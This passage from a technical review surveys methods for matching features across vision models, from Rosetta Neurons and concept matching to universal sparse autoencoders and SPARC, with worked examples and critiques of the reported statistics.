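*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to eight models with different architectures and training. Five were image-recognition models: a supervised ResNet-50, two versions of DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), a version of CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers. A GAN generated 1,600 images, and the recognition models processed them. The researchers resized the activation maps to a common grid and computed correlations between neurons from all layers, across images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours.

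About 50 concepts typically recurred across the models. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, contours and shading.

The matches between recognition models are indirect. A CLIP neuron and a DINO neuron count as a match if both pair with the same GAN neuron, but two neurons that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with the GAN neuron, the correlation between them could be anywhere from about 0 to 1. Matches can also reflect context. In *Rosetta Neurons*, a GAN neuron and a DINO neuron that seemed to detect dogs' tongues were both active where the tongue would normally be on a dog whose tongue was not visible.

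In a 2026 follow-up with newer and larger models, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues matched neurons in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio with neurons in image generators of similar size, using 50,000 generated images. This time, they counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's single nearest neighbour, but they set no minimum correlation. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size.

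In trained models, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. With α = 0.6, the largest model would have about five times as many shared neurons as the smallest, but shared neurons would make up about a third as large a fraction of its total.

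Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of superposition. They assume that the importance of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and that a network has a limited budget for giving features neurons of their own. The budget is proportional to N. Isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing returns, so the best allocation gives feature r an isolation of

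(r₀/r)^β − 1,

up to a cutoff r₀, beyond which features remain mixed together. Adding this up over all features up to the cutoff gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the total must equal the budget, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

On this account, neurons dominated by one feature look similar in every network, while neurons that mix features differ between networks. As a partial check, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether individual OpenCLIP neurons responded to a single visual feature. In larger models, it answered yes for a larger proportion of the shared neurons and a smaller proportion of the others. Mixed neurons may still contain features that the models share, so a falling proportion of matched neurons does not show that larger models have less in common.

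### Concepts made from many neurons

Later studies first grouped the activity of many neurons into concepts and then matched the concepts. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, compared four video models, each trained for a different task: tracking hidden objects, classifying actions, reconstructing masked video, or matching videos with text. The researchers divided 30 videos into small regions of space and time with similar activity and grouped these regions into concepts using Convex-NMF. Each concept marks certain parts of the videos. The score for four concepts, one from each model, is the volume of video that all four mark divided by the volume that at least one marks.

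Kowal and colleagues kept the 15% of concepts that mattered most to each model's output and required an overlap of more than 15%. For two types of action, they found 40 four-way matches with an average overlap of 17.1%. These matches are closer than that figure suggests, because overlap shrinks as more models are added. Suppose each of four matched concepts marks 100 patches, 45 that all four mark and 55 that no other concept marks. The four-way overlap is then 45/265, or 17%, while any two of the concepts overlap by 45/155, or 29%.

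The average over all four-way combinations, only 0.6%, is a weak baseline. The selection rule guaranteed that the chosen matches averaged more than 15%, and searching a huge number of combinations can produce some high overlaps by chance. Shuffling the videos and repeating the search would show how many of the 40 matches to expect from unrelated concepts.

The matched concepts in early layers marked positions in the video, and many in middle layers followed objects. Every model except the object tracker also had concepts that followed hands. The tracker was trained on synthetic videos of moving objects, which may explain the difference.

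Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a cluster of tokens, which can have a curved shape, rather than as a direction. They studied four ViT-Base encoders: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE. From each of about 320,000 ImageNet pictures they took one averaged patch token. After reducing the tokens to fewer dimensions, they clustered them and gave each token a membership score between 0 and 1 for every cluster. If P and Q are the membership scores for two concepts from different models, the distance between the concepts is the average of

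| |P(i) − P(j)| − |Q(i) − Q(j)| |

over all pairs of images i and j. It is small when the two concepts separate the same pairs of images.

For every pair of models, features matched more closely in early layers than in late ones, and the features of DINO and MAE matched each other more closely than they matched those of CLIP or the supervised encoder. DINO, MAE and the supervised encoder were all trained on ImageNet, so the training objective probably explains part of this pattern. In the sixth layers of DINO and MAE, the most closely matched concepts included blurriness and zebra stripes.

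The absolute scores are hard to interpret because rare concepts look similar under this measure even when they are unrelated. If two concepts each cover 1% of the tokens and never overlap, their distance is only about 0.04, since most pairs of tokens belong to neither. Repeating the analysis on a single model gave less consistent results in later layers, with an agreement of about 0.84 for most models, so some of the apparent divergence in those layers may come from the clustering.

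Vielhaben and colleagues argue that describing concepts as directions can distort such comparisons. One would expect a layer to be most similar to one of its neighbours, so they tested how often this was true. On patch tokens, their clusters did better than directions from principal component analysis for three of the four encoders, but they did not test SAEs.

### Predicting a concept from the other model

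One-to-one matching fails when a feature is split, so *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) predicts concepts instead of pairing them. The method extracts ten concepts per image class from each model, using crops of the images. A sparse linear regression then predicts each concept's coefficients from all the raw activations of the other model. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients on new images.

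They tested the method on two ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise birds. In one network's training images, a pink square often appeared with one species of duck, while in the other's it appeared at random and was useless for classification. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0), but they predicted two other concepts of the same class well. The method can thus detect that a network lacks one specific concept.

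Most concepts in the compared networks scored above 0.6. DINO and MAE, both fine-tuned on bird pictures, averaged 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds. This gap is difficult to interpret. The two copies of DINO started from the same pretrained weights, so two independently trained DINO models might score below 0.89. Fine-tuning on the same birds may also have made DINO and MAE more alike.

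Some important concepts did not transfer between models. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, but when Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted it from a small ViT, the prediction responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. They also replaced a concept's coefficients with the predicted ones and ran the classifier. For important concepts, worse predictions changed the output more, so the similarity scores reflect differences that affect the model's behaviour.

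Increasing the number of concepts per class from 10 to 20 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, which resembles the lower stability of large SAE dictionaries.

### Matching SAE features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much superposition can lower a matching score. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur alone, and another has a neuron that mixes fur, stripes and sky equally. If the three features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the mixed neuron, scaled to the same variance, is

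(fur + stripes + sky)/√3.

Suppose a neuron in one model responds only to fur, and a neuron in another responds equally to fur and two other features. If the three features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. In general, an equal mixture of n such features has a correlation of 1/√n with each one. If both neurons mix two features and have only one in common, the correlation is 0.5. Two networks could therefore represent exactly the same features and still match poorly neuron by neuron.

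If the features are sparse enough and the networks mix them suitably, an exact recovery method would extract the same features from both networks and raise the score to 1. An SAE only approximates this, so Longon and colleagues tested how much SAEs help in practice. They trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with two seeds for each size. With 16 and 32 neurons, SAE features matched much better between seeds than neurons did. With 8 neurons they matched worse, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features.

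The researchers then trained pairs of ResNet-50 and ViT-Base networks on ImageNet with different seeds and fitted a separate TopK SAE to each network. They compared the networks on 50,000 images, using a version of one-to-one matching that allows for dictionaries of different sizes. In the ViT, SAE features agreed better than neurons at both a middle and a deep layer, and the gain was larger at the deep layer. In the ResNet, SAE features agreed better than neurons at the deep layer but worse at the middle one. Longon and colleagues show these changes only in charts. The percentages they report, 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the ViT, are improvements in predicting human brain activity, not in agreement between networks.

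The result also depends on the measure. When Longon and colleagues used linear regression instead of matching, one network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But in both architectures, predicting SAE features from SAE features worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. They suggest this is because the errors of the two SAEs add up. They also acknowledge that an SAE may construct new representations instead of uncovering existing ones.

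These experiments support the view that neuron matching understates how much two training runs have in common. Each pair of models shared its architecture, data and labels, so the experiments provide no evidence about encoders trained with different objectives. Longon and colleagues leave comparisons between architectures to future work.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) also matched independently trained SAEs, but within one ViT. They trained SAEs on class tokens from different layers and stages of training and paired features by the rank correlation of their activity. This pairing fails if either SAE has not learned the feature, so they also applied the first SAE directly to the other layer's tokens and used whichever score was higher. The second method is unsuitable for comparing CLIP with DINOv2 because their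 axes differ.

None of these studies matches independently trained SAEs of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 feature by feature, which would be the most direct test of whether these encoders share features. The 162-model comparison by Mahner and colleagues comes close, but it does not use sparse dictionaries.

### Seed noise, split features and cost

A direct comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 would be affected by the randomness of both SAEs. A standard statistical formula for noisy measurements gives a rough idea of how much:

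expected correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between seeds for each encoder. With the seed correlations that Choi and colleagues measured for TopK SAEs with K = 32, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.82 for dictionaries of 3,072 features and about 0.37 for dictionaries of 12,288, even if the underlying features are identical.

An observed correlation of 0.35 would thus suggest a true correlation of 0.43 in the small dictionaries but 0.93 in the large ones. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes the two SAEs' errors are independent. Matching by activity also selects the highest correlations, which could push the score above the calculated ceiling.

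Researchers could train several SAEs per encoder with different seeds, identify the CLIP features that recur across seeds, and look for each one in all the DINOv2 dictionaries. If a stable CLIP feature were missing from every DINOv2 dictionary, randomness would be a less likely explanation than if they had checked only one. But the result would apply only to stable features, which would exclude most rare ones.

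More seeds would not fix split features if the encoders consistently divide the same information differently. For example, CLIP might separate dogs by breed, since captions often name breeds, while DINOv2 might separate them by body part. Regression on raw activations, which Kondapaneni and colleagues used, could reveal the shared information. But it would show only that DINOv2's tokens contain enough information to reconstruct a CLIP feature, and DINOv2 might still have no corresponding feature of its own.

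The amount of computation needed for matching depends on the method and the number of models. Kondapaneni and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics card to compare two ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the time to measure how important each concept was. Two SAEs with 6,144 features each have about 38 million possible pairs, which is manageable. Four such SAEs have about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so a search has to discard most of them early, as Kowal and colleagues did. Comparing ten encoders pair by pair, with five seeds each, would require 1,125 matchings. A joint dictionary avoids this search because each feature has the same index in every encoder, but the features are no longer found independently in each one.

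## Universal sparse autoencoders: one code for several encoders

A universal sparse autoencoder is one such joint dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one on activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ImageNet ViT. If feature 212 represents bolts, it should be active on bolts in all three models, although its direction is different in each model.

### One training step

Each vision model has its own SAE encoder and its own dictionary of 6,144 directions. Training repeats four steps:

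1. The program draws one of the three models at random, say DINOv2, and takes its tokens for a batch of images.
2. DINOv2's SAE encoder turns these tokens into a code, keeping only the largest coefficients for each token.
3. All three dictionaries rebuild their own model's tokens for the same images from this one code.
4. The program adds up the three errors and updates only DINOv2's SAE encoder and dictionary.

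If the program draws model i, the code is

Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)),

and the loss is

Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖,

where A⁽ʲ⁾ contains the tokens of model j and D⁽ʲ⁾ is its dictionary. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared errors. In practice, Thasarathan and colleagues replaced this with the sum of absolute errors, which made training smoother and the features easier to interpret. This change is unrelated to the L1 penalty on coefficients in older SAEs.

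The loss favours giving each concept the same feature number in every model's dictionary. Suppose a patch of striped fur has the token (3, 4) in DINOv2 and (4, 0, 3) in SigLIP. In both dictionaries, feature 1 is fur and feature 2 is stripes. Fur is (1, 0) in DINOv2's dictionary and (0, 0, 1) in SigLIP's, while stripes is (0, 1) in DINOv2's and (1, 0, 0) in SigLIP's. The code (3, 4) then rebuilds both tokens exactly. If SigLIP's dictionary listed stripes first and fur second, the same code would give (3, 0, 4) instead of (4, 0, 3), an error of √2. The code (4, 3) would rebuild SigLIP's token correctly, but it would give (4, 3) instead of (3, 4) for DINOv2, also an error of √2.

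With three models, each training step draws one model, produces a code from it, and reconstructs the activations of all three from that code. This is a compromise between computation per step and speed of convergence. Producing a code from every model and reconstructing all three from each code would require nine reconstructions per step instead of three. Using one random pair would require only one, but Thasarathan and colleagues note that training would then converge slowly. Training with their method took about three days on a single graphics card.

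The update rule pushes the SAE encoders, rather than the dictionaries, to agree across models. The program updates DINOv2's dictionary only when DINOv2 has produced the code, and this dictionary affects only the error in reconstructing DINOv2's tokens. If the program clears unused gradients after every step, as is usual, the dictionary never learns from a code produced by SigLIP or the ViT. DINOv2's SAE encoder, however, learns from the errors in reconstructing all three models' tokens.

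A shared feature in a universal SAE is therefore weaker evidence than a match between separately trained dictionaries. Suppose the ViT has a direction for cows, and DINOv2 has directions for brown fur and horns but not for cows. DINOv2's SAE encoder could learn to activate the cow feature wherever brown fur and horns appear together, because this helps reconstruct the ViT's tokens. The feature would be active on the same patches in both models, but this would show only that DINOv2's tokens contain enough information to detect a cow. Predicting concepts from raw activations, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did, has the same limitation.

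Thasarathan and colleagues also had to align the three models' tokens. They used patch tokens from each model's final layer on ImageNet's training images, and dropped the class tokens of DINOv2 and the ViT because SigLIP has none. They interpolated DINOv2's finer grid of patches to match the 16-pixel patches of the other two, and standardised each model's tokens so that a model with large activations would not dominate the loss. The method became more sensitive to its training settings as they added models, and they had to search for settings that worked.

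### Rebuilding one model from another

If the code captures something the models share, a code from one model should help to rebuild the tokens of another. Thasarathan and colleagues report these values of R²:

| Model that produces the code | SigLIP's tokens | DINOv2's tokens | ViT's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

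The diagonal shows how well each model's code reconstructs its own tokens. These values are somewhat lower than with separate SAEs, which explained about 0.8 of the variance for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two models. Sharing a dictionary therefore lowers the explained fraction by about 0.03 to 0.11.

The other six values average 0.33, half the average on the diagonal. All six are positive, so each model's code does better than predicting the average token. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, reran the method on the same kinds of model and got a similar 0.61 within models but only 0.20 across them. The amount of shared variance therefore seems to depend considerably on training details.

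A DINOv2 code may fail to rebuild SigLIP's tokens because DINOv2 lacks the information, or because the information did not fit into a few active features. The score of about 0.31 therefore does not show that the models share only a third of their content. An ordinary linear regression from DINOv2's tokens to SigLIP's, without the sparse code, would help separate these explanations. If the regression also reached only about 0.31, the sparse code would not be the bottleneck.

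The dictionary also works on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. Thasarathan and colleagues tested it without further training on CelebA (celebrity portraits) and DTD (textures). When it reconstructed DINOv2's tokens from DINOv2's own activations, R² fell from 0.77 on ImageNet to 0.75 on the portraits and 0.69 on the textures. R² for the ViT fell further, from 0.59 to 0.45 on the portraits and 0.46 on the textures. Some features responded sensibly to new subjects. One that was active on the lower jaws of animals in ImageNet was also active on human jaws, and one for checkerboards was active on both tiled textures and crossword puzzles.

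### Firing entropy

Reconstruction scores describe whole models. To find out which individual features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in each model on ImageNet's validation images. They say that a feature fires on a patch if its coefficient exceeds a threshold τ. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's firings that come from model i, its firing entropy is

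−(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where M is the number of models and a term with pᵢ = 0 counts as zero. Dividing by log M keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A feature that fires on 100 patches in each of the three models has shares of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and its entropy is log 3/log 3 = 1. If it fires on 100 patches in two models and none in the third, the shares are ½, ½ and 0, and the entropy is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. A feature that fires in only one model has an entropy of 0.

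The feature entropies peaked at 1 and near 0.6, which suggests that one group of features is common to all three models and another is common to two. More than 1,000 features, at least a sixth of the dictionary, were at the upper peak, and few had an entropy below 0.2. On the texture pictures, a third peak appeared for features that fire in a single model, so how universal a feature seems depends partly on the images.

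The second peak may include features that belong mainly to one model, as well as features shared by two. For example, a feature with counts of 78, 11 and 11 has an entropy of 0.62, nearly the same as one split evenly between two models. The separate counts for each model would show which kind is more common.

Entropy also ignores which images a feature fires on. A feature that fires on 100 pictures of dogs in DINOv2, 100 pictures of cars in SigLIP and 100 pictures of beaches in the ViT would have the maximum entropy of 1.

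### Co-firing on the same patch

The co-fire proportion corrects for this. A co-fire is a patch on which the feature fires in all three models, and the proportion for model i is

number of co-fires / number of firings in model i.

If a feature fires on 100 patches in each model, and 30 of these are the same in all three, the co-fire proportion is 0.3 for every model. The dog, car and beach feature would score 0.

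Thasarathan and colleagues calculated this proportion for the 1,000 features in each model that contribute most to its reconstruction. The averages were 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the ViT. About 100 of the features had proportions between 0.5 and 0.8. So even for these features, most firings in one model do not coincide with firings in both of the others.

An average near 0.3 still indicates considerable agreement, because a patch counts only if all three models fire on it. If SigLIP and the ViT each fired on 55% of the patches where DINOv2 fires, independently of each other, both would fire on about 30% of those patches (0.55²).

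The co-fire proportion expected by chance depends on how common the feature is. With 64 active features per patch, a feature in a dictionary of this size would fire on about 1% of patches on average. Three unrelated features with that frequency would have a proportion of 0.01², or 0.0001, so 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence of a link. But three unrelated features that each fire on half of all patches would reach 0.25. Shuffling the images for two of the models and recounting would give the chance level for each feature.

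The loss doesn't force the SAE encoders to activate the same features for a patch. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) found that in a version trained on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, only 45% of features were ever active in all three parts.

DINOv2's lower average cannot show that SigLIP and the ViT share more features with each other than with DINOv2, although Thasarathan and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A co-fire requires all three models to fire. Each feature therefore has the same number of co-fires in every model, and its proportions differ only because it fires on different numbers of patches in each. For example, if a feature fires on 112 patches in DINOv2, 88 in SigLIP and 92 in the ViT, with 30 co-fires, the proportions are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.33. These are close to the reported averages, but DINOv2's is lowest only because the feature fires on more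 patches there. The averages may also cover different sets of features, because each is calculated over that model's own top 1,000.

The reconstruction scores suggest the opposite. Averaged over both directions, R² is lowest between SigLIP and the ViT, at about 0.28, compared with about 0.34 between SigLIP and DINOv2 and about 0.38 between DINOv2 and the ViT. The order stays the same when each score is divided by the score for reconstructing the target model's tokens from its own code. Counting co-fires for each pair of models separately would be a more direct test.

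### Are shared features more important?

Thasarathan and colleagues measure a feature's importance by its energy, which they define somewhat differently from Papadimitriou and colleagues:

energyₖ = ‖(average of zₖ) dₖ‖².

Here dₖ is the feature's direction. If dₖ has length 1, the energy is the square of the average coefficient. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the average coefficient without squaring it.

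"Universal Sparse Autoencoders" reports that features with more co-fires had more energy, with a correlation of 0.63 across the whole dictionary and 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-fires. The paper concludes that the most important features are also highly universal.

However, they correlated energy with the number of co-fires, not the co-fire proportion. A feature that fires often will usually have more co-fires and more energy, whether or not the models agree on it unusually well. The following four invented features show the effect. Each fires equally often in all three models on a set of 10,000 patches, always with a coefficient of 1:

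| Feature | Firings per model | Co-fires | Co-fire proportion | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 2,000 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Fur | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Wheels | 500 | 150 | 0.3 | 0.0025 |
| Bolts | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |

All four are equally universal by the co-fire proportion, but the correlation between co-fires and energy is 0.97. A correlation of 0.63 or 0.89 could therefore come largely from differences in how often features fire. The correlation is higher among features with many co-fires, but those features also have to fire often, so this doesn't rule out frequency as the explanation.

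A better test would compare features that fire equally often to see whether those with a higher co-fire proportion have more energy. The link may well hold. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' experiments, high-energy features recurred across seeds much more reliably than the rest, which suggests that they reflect something stable in the model, though frequency could also explain that result. The universal loss is another reason to expect a link, because it rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of all three models.

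Thasarathan and colleagues show eight examples, all from the 100 features with the highest energy. Besides colours, bolts and dog faces, the examples include thin, wiry objects, open animal jaws, and the contrast between an object and its background, such as a bird against the sky. The bolt feature is active on both metal and rubber, and the dog-face feature is active on the face but not the eyes. Other shared features cover shell and wood textures, auditoriums, and places where an object touches the ground. Shared features therefore range from simple colours to fairly abstract relations, but the examples don't show how common each kind is. The researchers could not identify a meaning for a small percentage of the dictionary's features.

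### Features of a single model

Low firing entropy identifies features that fire mainly in one model. For DINOv2, Thasarathan and colleagues found many that concern space and perspective. Two respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two others respond to scenes tilted left or right. Others respond to objects at different depths, surfaces that slope uphill, the top faces and corners of boxes, and the rims of domes.

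DINOv2's training could explain this. Matching outputs across different crops of an image may favor features that describe the scene's layout. Predicting hidden patches may do the same, because lines and surfaces often continue across them. Captions and class labels, by contrast, rarely include information such as the position of a vanishing point.

SigLIP's own features often combine an object with its written form. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", sometimes to only some of its letters, on signs and bottle caps. Another responds to musical instruments and musical notes, and a third to the letter C. Thasarathan and colleagues used only SigLIP's image encoder, so these links must exist in its image tokens. The links are consistent with SigLIP's training, in which a picture of a star and a picture of the word may both have captions about stars.

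These are selected examples, and a feature that fires in only one model does not prove that the others lack the information. Crosscoders, which are joint dictionaries for language models, have produced misleading results of this kind. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty assigned 3,176 features only to the chatbot, but most of them were at least partly present in the original model.

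Minder and colleagues identified two causes. Sometimes the penalty had shrunk a feature's direction in the original model to zero because the feature was weaker there. In other cases, the original model represented the same information with a different combination of features. Training with BatchTopK instead of the penalty largely removed both problems.

The universal SAE has no L1 penalty on its directions, so the first cause does not apply directly, but the second could. DINOv2 might use one feature for converging lines, while SigLIP represents them as a mixture of features for roads, corridors and railway tracks. The feature for converging lines would then have an entropy near 0 even though both models can detect them. Trying to predict that feature's coefficients from SigLIP's tokens would test whether SigLIP lacks the information.

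The method may also make single-model features look rarer than they are. Suppose a feature fires only in DINOv2. If SigLIP's dictionary learns only from SigLIP's codes, it gets no training signal for this feature, so the feature's direction in SigLIP stays at its random starting value. Whenever the feature is active in a DINOv2 code, it adds a random vector to the reconstruction of SigLIP's tokens and raises the loss. Training therefore discourages DINOv2's SAE encoder from using the feature unless it helps DINOv2's own reconstruction more than it harms the others. The small number of features with an entropy below 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that the models have few features of their own.

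### Visualising one feature in several models

A shared number makes it easy to ask how different models represent the same feature. Activation maximization is an established technique that creates an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible. It starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the activation. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for the same feature in each model and call the method coordinated activation maximization. For feature k and model i, they look for the image x that maximises

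zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x),

where R penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some constraint of this kind, the method tends to produce noise that activates the feature but means nothing to a person. They use a version that treats an image as a sum of waves and adjusts only the waves' positions, leaving their strengths fixed.

Each model produces its own image for a feature, so differences between the images can reveal differences in the feature across models. For "curves", "crosses", "round objects" and "keypads", all three models produced recognisable versions of the same thing. DINOv2's versions of simpler features had larger shapes than the other models' versions, and its curve feature responded more strongly to large curves. For "brown grass", some images contained birds, although in photographs the feature was active on the grass. The feature may therefore respond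 partly to animals that often appear in grass, which the photographs alone had not made obvious.

Thasarathan and colleagues compare by eye the images that activate a feature most strongly. This is more useful for generating hypotheses than for measuring agreement, partly because such an image may not resemble the photographs in which the feature is usually active.

### Do separate SAEs find the same features?

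Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model to check whether the joint features also appear without joint training. They used Hungarian matching to compare each SAE's decoder directions with the universal SAE's directions for that model. Cosine similarity is valid here because both sets of directions belong to the same model.

| Model | Average cosine | Features above 0.5 | Average cosine, 1,000 features with most co-fires |
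|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.36 | 26% | 0.65 |
| SigLIP | 0.30 | 23% | 0.40 |
| ViT | 0.41 | 38% | 0.52 |
| Random directions | 0.13 | 0% | |

The first column is the area under a curve that shows the share of features whose cosine exceeds each threshold between 0 and 1. This area equals the average cosine. For example, if two features have cosines of 0.2 and 0.6, the share is 1 up to 0.2 and ½ from 0.2 to 0.6, so the area is 1 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4, their average.

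All three models are well above the random baseline, so joint and separate training find some of the same features. Many features are unmatched, though, and Thasarathan and colleagues conclude from this that joint training uncovers shared features that separate training seems to miss.

That conclusion requires knowing how well two SAEs trained separately on the same model agree when only the seed differs. The paper does not report this comparison in the main text or the appendix. If two such SAEs for DINOv2 also agreed at 0.36, ordinary variation between runs would be enough to explain the unmatched joint features.

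In seed tests of TopK SAEs on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues got an agreement of 0.54 with 2,000 features, and Choi and colleagues got 0.73 to 0.78 with 6,144. The figure of 0.36 is low by comparison, so joint training probably changes the dictionary. But the experiments differ in loss, data and training length, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from joint training.

A changed dictionary also doesn't necessarily contain new information. The universal SAE has the same number of features as each separate SAE but must describe three models instead of one, so it may combine features that a separate SAE keeps apart. If a direction in the universal SAE is an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions from a separate SAE, its cosine with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The comparison would count it as unmatched even though the separate SAE already contains all five directions.

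The features with the most co-fires match features in separate SAEs better in every model, which supports the view that widely shared features are real. The match improves a lot for DINOv2, from 0.36 to 0.65, but only a little for SigLIP, from 0.30 to 0.40. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's training with text gives it more distinctive features. SigLIP's SAEs may also vary more between seeds, or its SAE encoder may have learned to detect features that mainly help to reconstruct the other two models' activations, as in the example of the cow. Frequency complicates this comparison too, because features with many co-fires fire often, and frequent features are the most likely to recur in any two runs.

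Training several universal SAEs and several separate ones, all with different seeds, would properly test the claim that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses. Such a feature should appear in most of the universal SAEs and in none of the separate ones, either as a single feature or as a combination of features.

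## Joint dictionaries that enforce or separate shared features

The loss of a universal SAE encourages different models to activate the same features but does not require it. SPARC requires it by selecting one set of active features for all models. Other joint dictionaries reserve some features for individual models to separate model-specific content from shared content.

### One selection for all models

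SPARC uses one vector per image or caption instead of patch tokens. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' main experiment combined DINOv2's vector for an image with CLIP's vectors for the same image and its caption. They trained SPARC on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 8,192 features and K = 64.

Each model s has its own SAE encoder, which turns the vector aˢ into scores:

hˢ = Wˢ(aˢ − bˢ) + cˢ,

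where bˢ and cˢ are learned offsets. The program adds the scores of all models and selects the K features with the highest totals. Each model then keeps its own scores for the selected features, with negative scores set to zero. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call this Global TopK.

Suppose there are four features and K = 1:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's scores | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
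| CLIP's scores | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Selecting features separately for each model would give feature 1 for DINOv2 and feature 3 for CLIP. Global TopK selects feature 4 for both, with a coefficient of 2 in DINOv2 and 3 in CLIP, although that feature doesn't have the highest score in either model.

A model with larger scores has more influence on which features Global TopK selects. If DINOv2's scores were ten times as large, the sums would be 30, 11, 4 and 23, and Global TopK would select feature 1 even though CLIP's score for it is zero.

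The loss also requires each model's code to rebuild the vectors of the others:

Σₛ E(aˢ, Dˢ(zˢ)) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(aᵗ, Dᵗ(zˢ)),

where zˢ is the code from model s, Dᵗ is the decoder of model t and E is a normalised squared error. The second sum is the cross-reconstruction loss. With three sets of vectors, each training step involves three reconstructions of a model from its own code and six from another model's code. Ten sets would require 100 reconstructions, but this is affordable once the vectors are stored. Training took under 25 minutes for three sets and about two hours for ten, on one graphics card.

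### How much agreement the joint selection creates

To test whether a feature means the same thing in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest coefficients in each model and counted their labels. If a_c and b_c are the two counts for label c, the similarity is

Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c).

The similarity measure is a version of the Jaccard overlap for counts. Suppose a feature's top images in DINOv2 are 40 dogs and 10 cats, and in CLIP they are 30 dogs and 20 cats. The similarity is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

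Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC with and without each of its two parts, and also trained a universal SAE on the same vectors:

| Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction loss | Features alive in all three | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (SPARC) | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | – | 45.3% | 0.22 |

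A feature is alive if it is ever active. SPARC's higher figure, 84.4% against 45.3% for the universal SAE, is not evidence of shared features. With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction loss, nothing connects the three SAEs, yet 85.7% of the feature numbers are alive in all three because few features are dead.

SPARC had no features that were alive in only one or two of the three sets. This follows almost directly from the joint selection, because a feature that is never selected is dead in all three sets, and one that is selected often will usually have a positive score in every model at least once.

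The Jaccard similarity is more informative, and its baseline, from the unconnected SAEs, is 0.17. However, the averages include dead features. If dead features count as zero, which fits the reported standard errors, the average similarity for features alive in both compared sets is about 0.95 for SPARC, 0.38 for the universal SAE and 0.18 for the unconnected SAEs. The universal SAE would then be well above the baseline, but still far below SPARC.

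Much of SPARC's lead could also come from joint selection itself. Joint selection without the cross-reconstruction loss gives 0.73, while the loss without joint selection gives 0.26. Suppose DINOv2's scores for a feature are high on dogs, while CLIP's are small random positive numbers. DINOv2's scores dominate the sum, so SPARC selects the feature only for pictures of dogs. CLIP's 50 highest coefficients must therefore also come from pictures of dogs, even though its scores contain no information about dogs.

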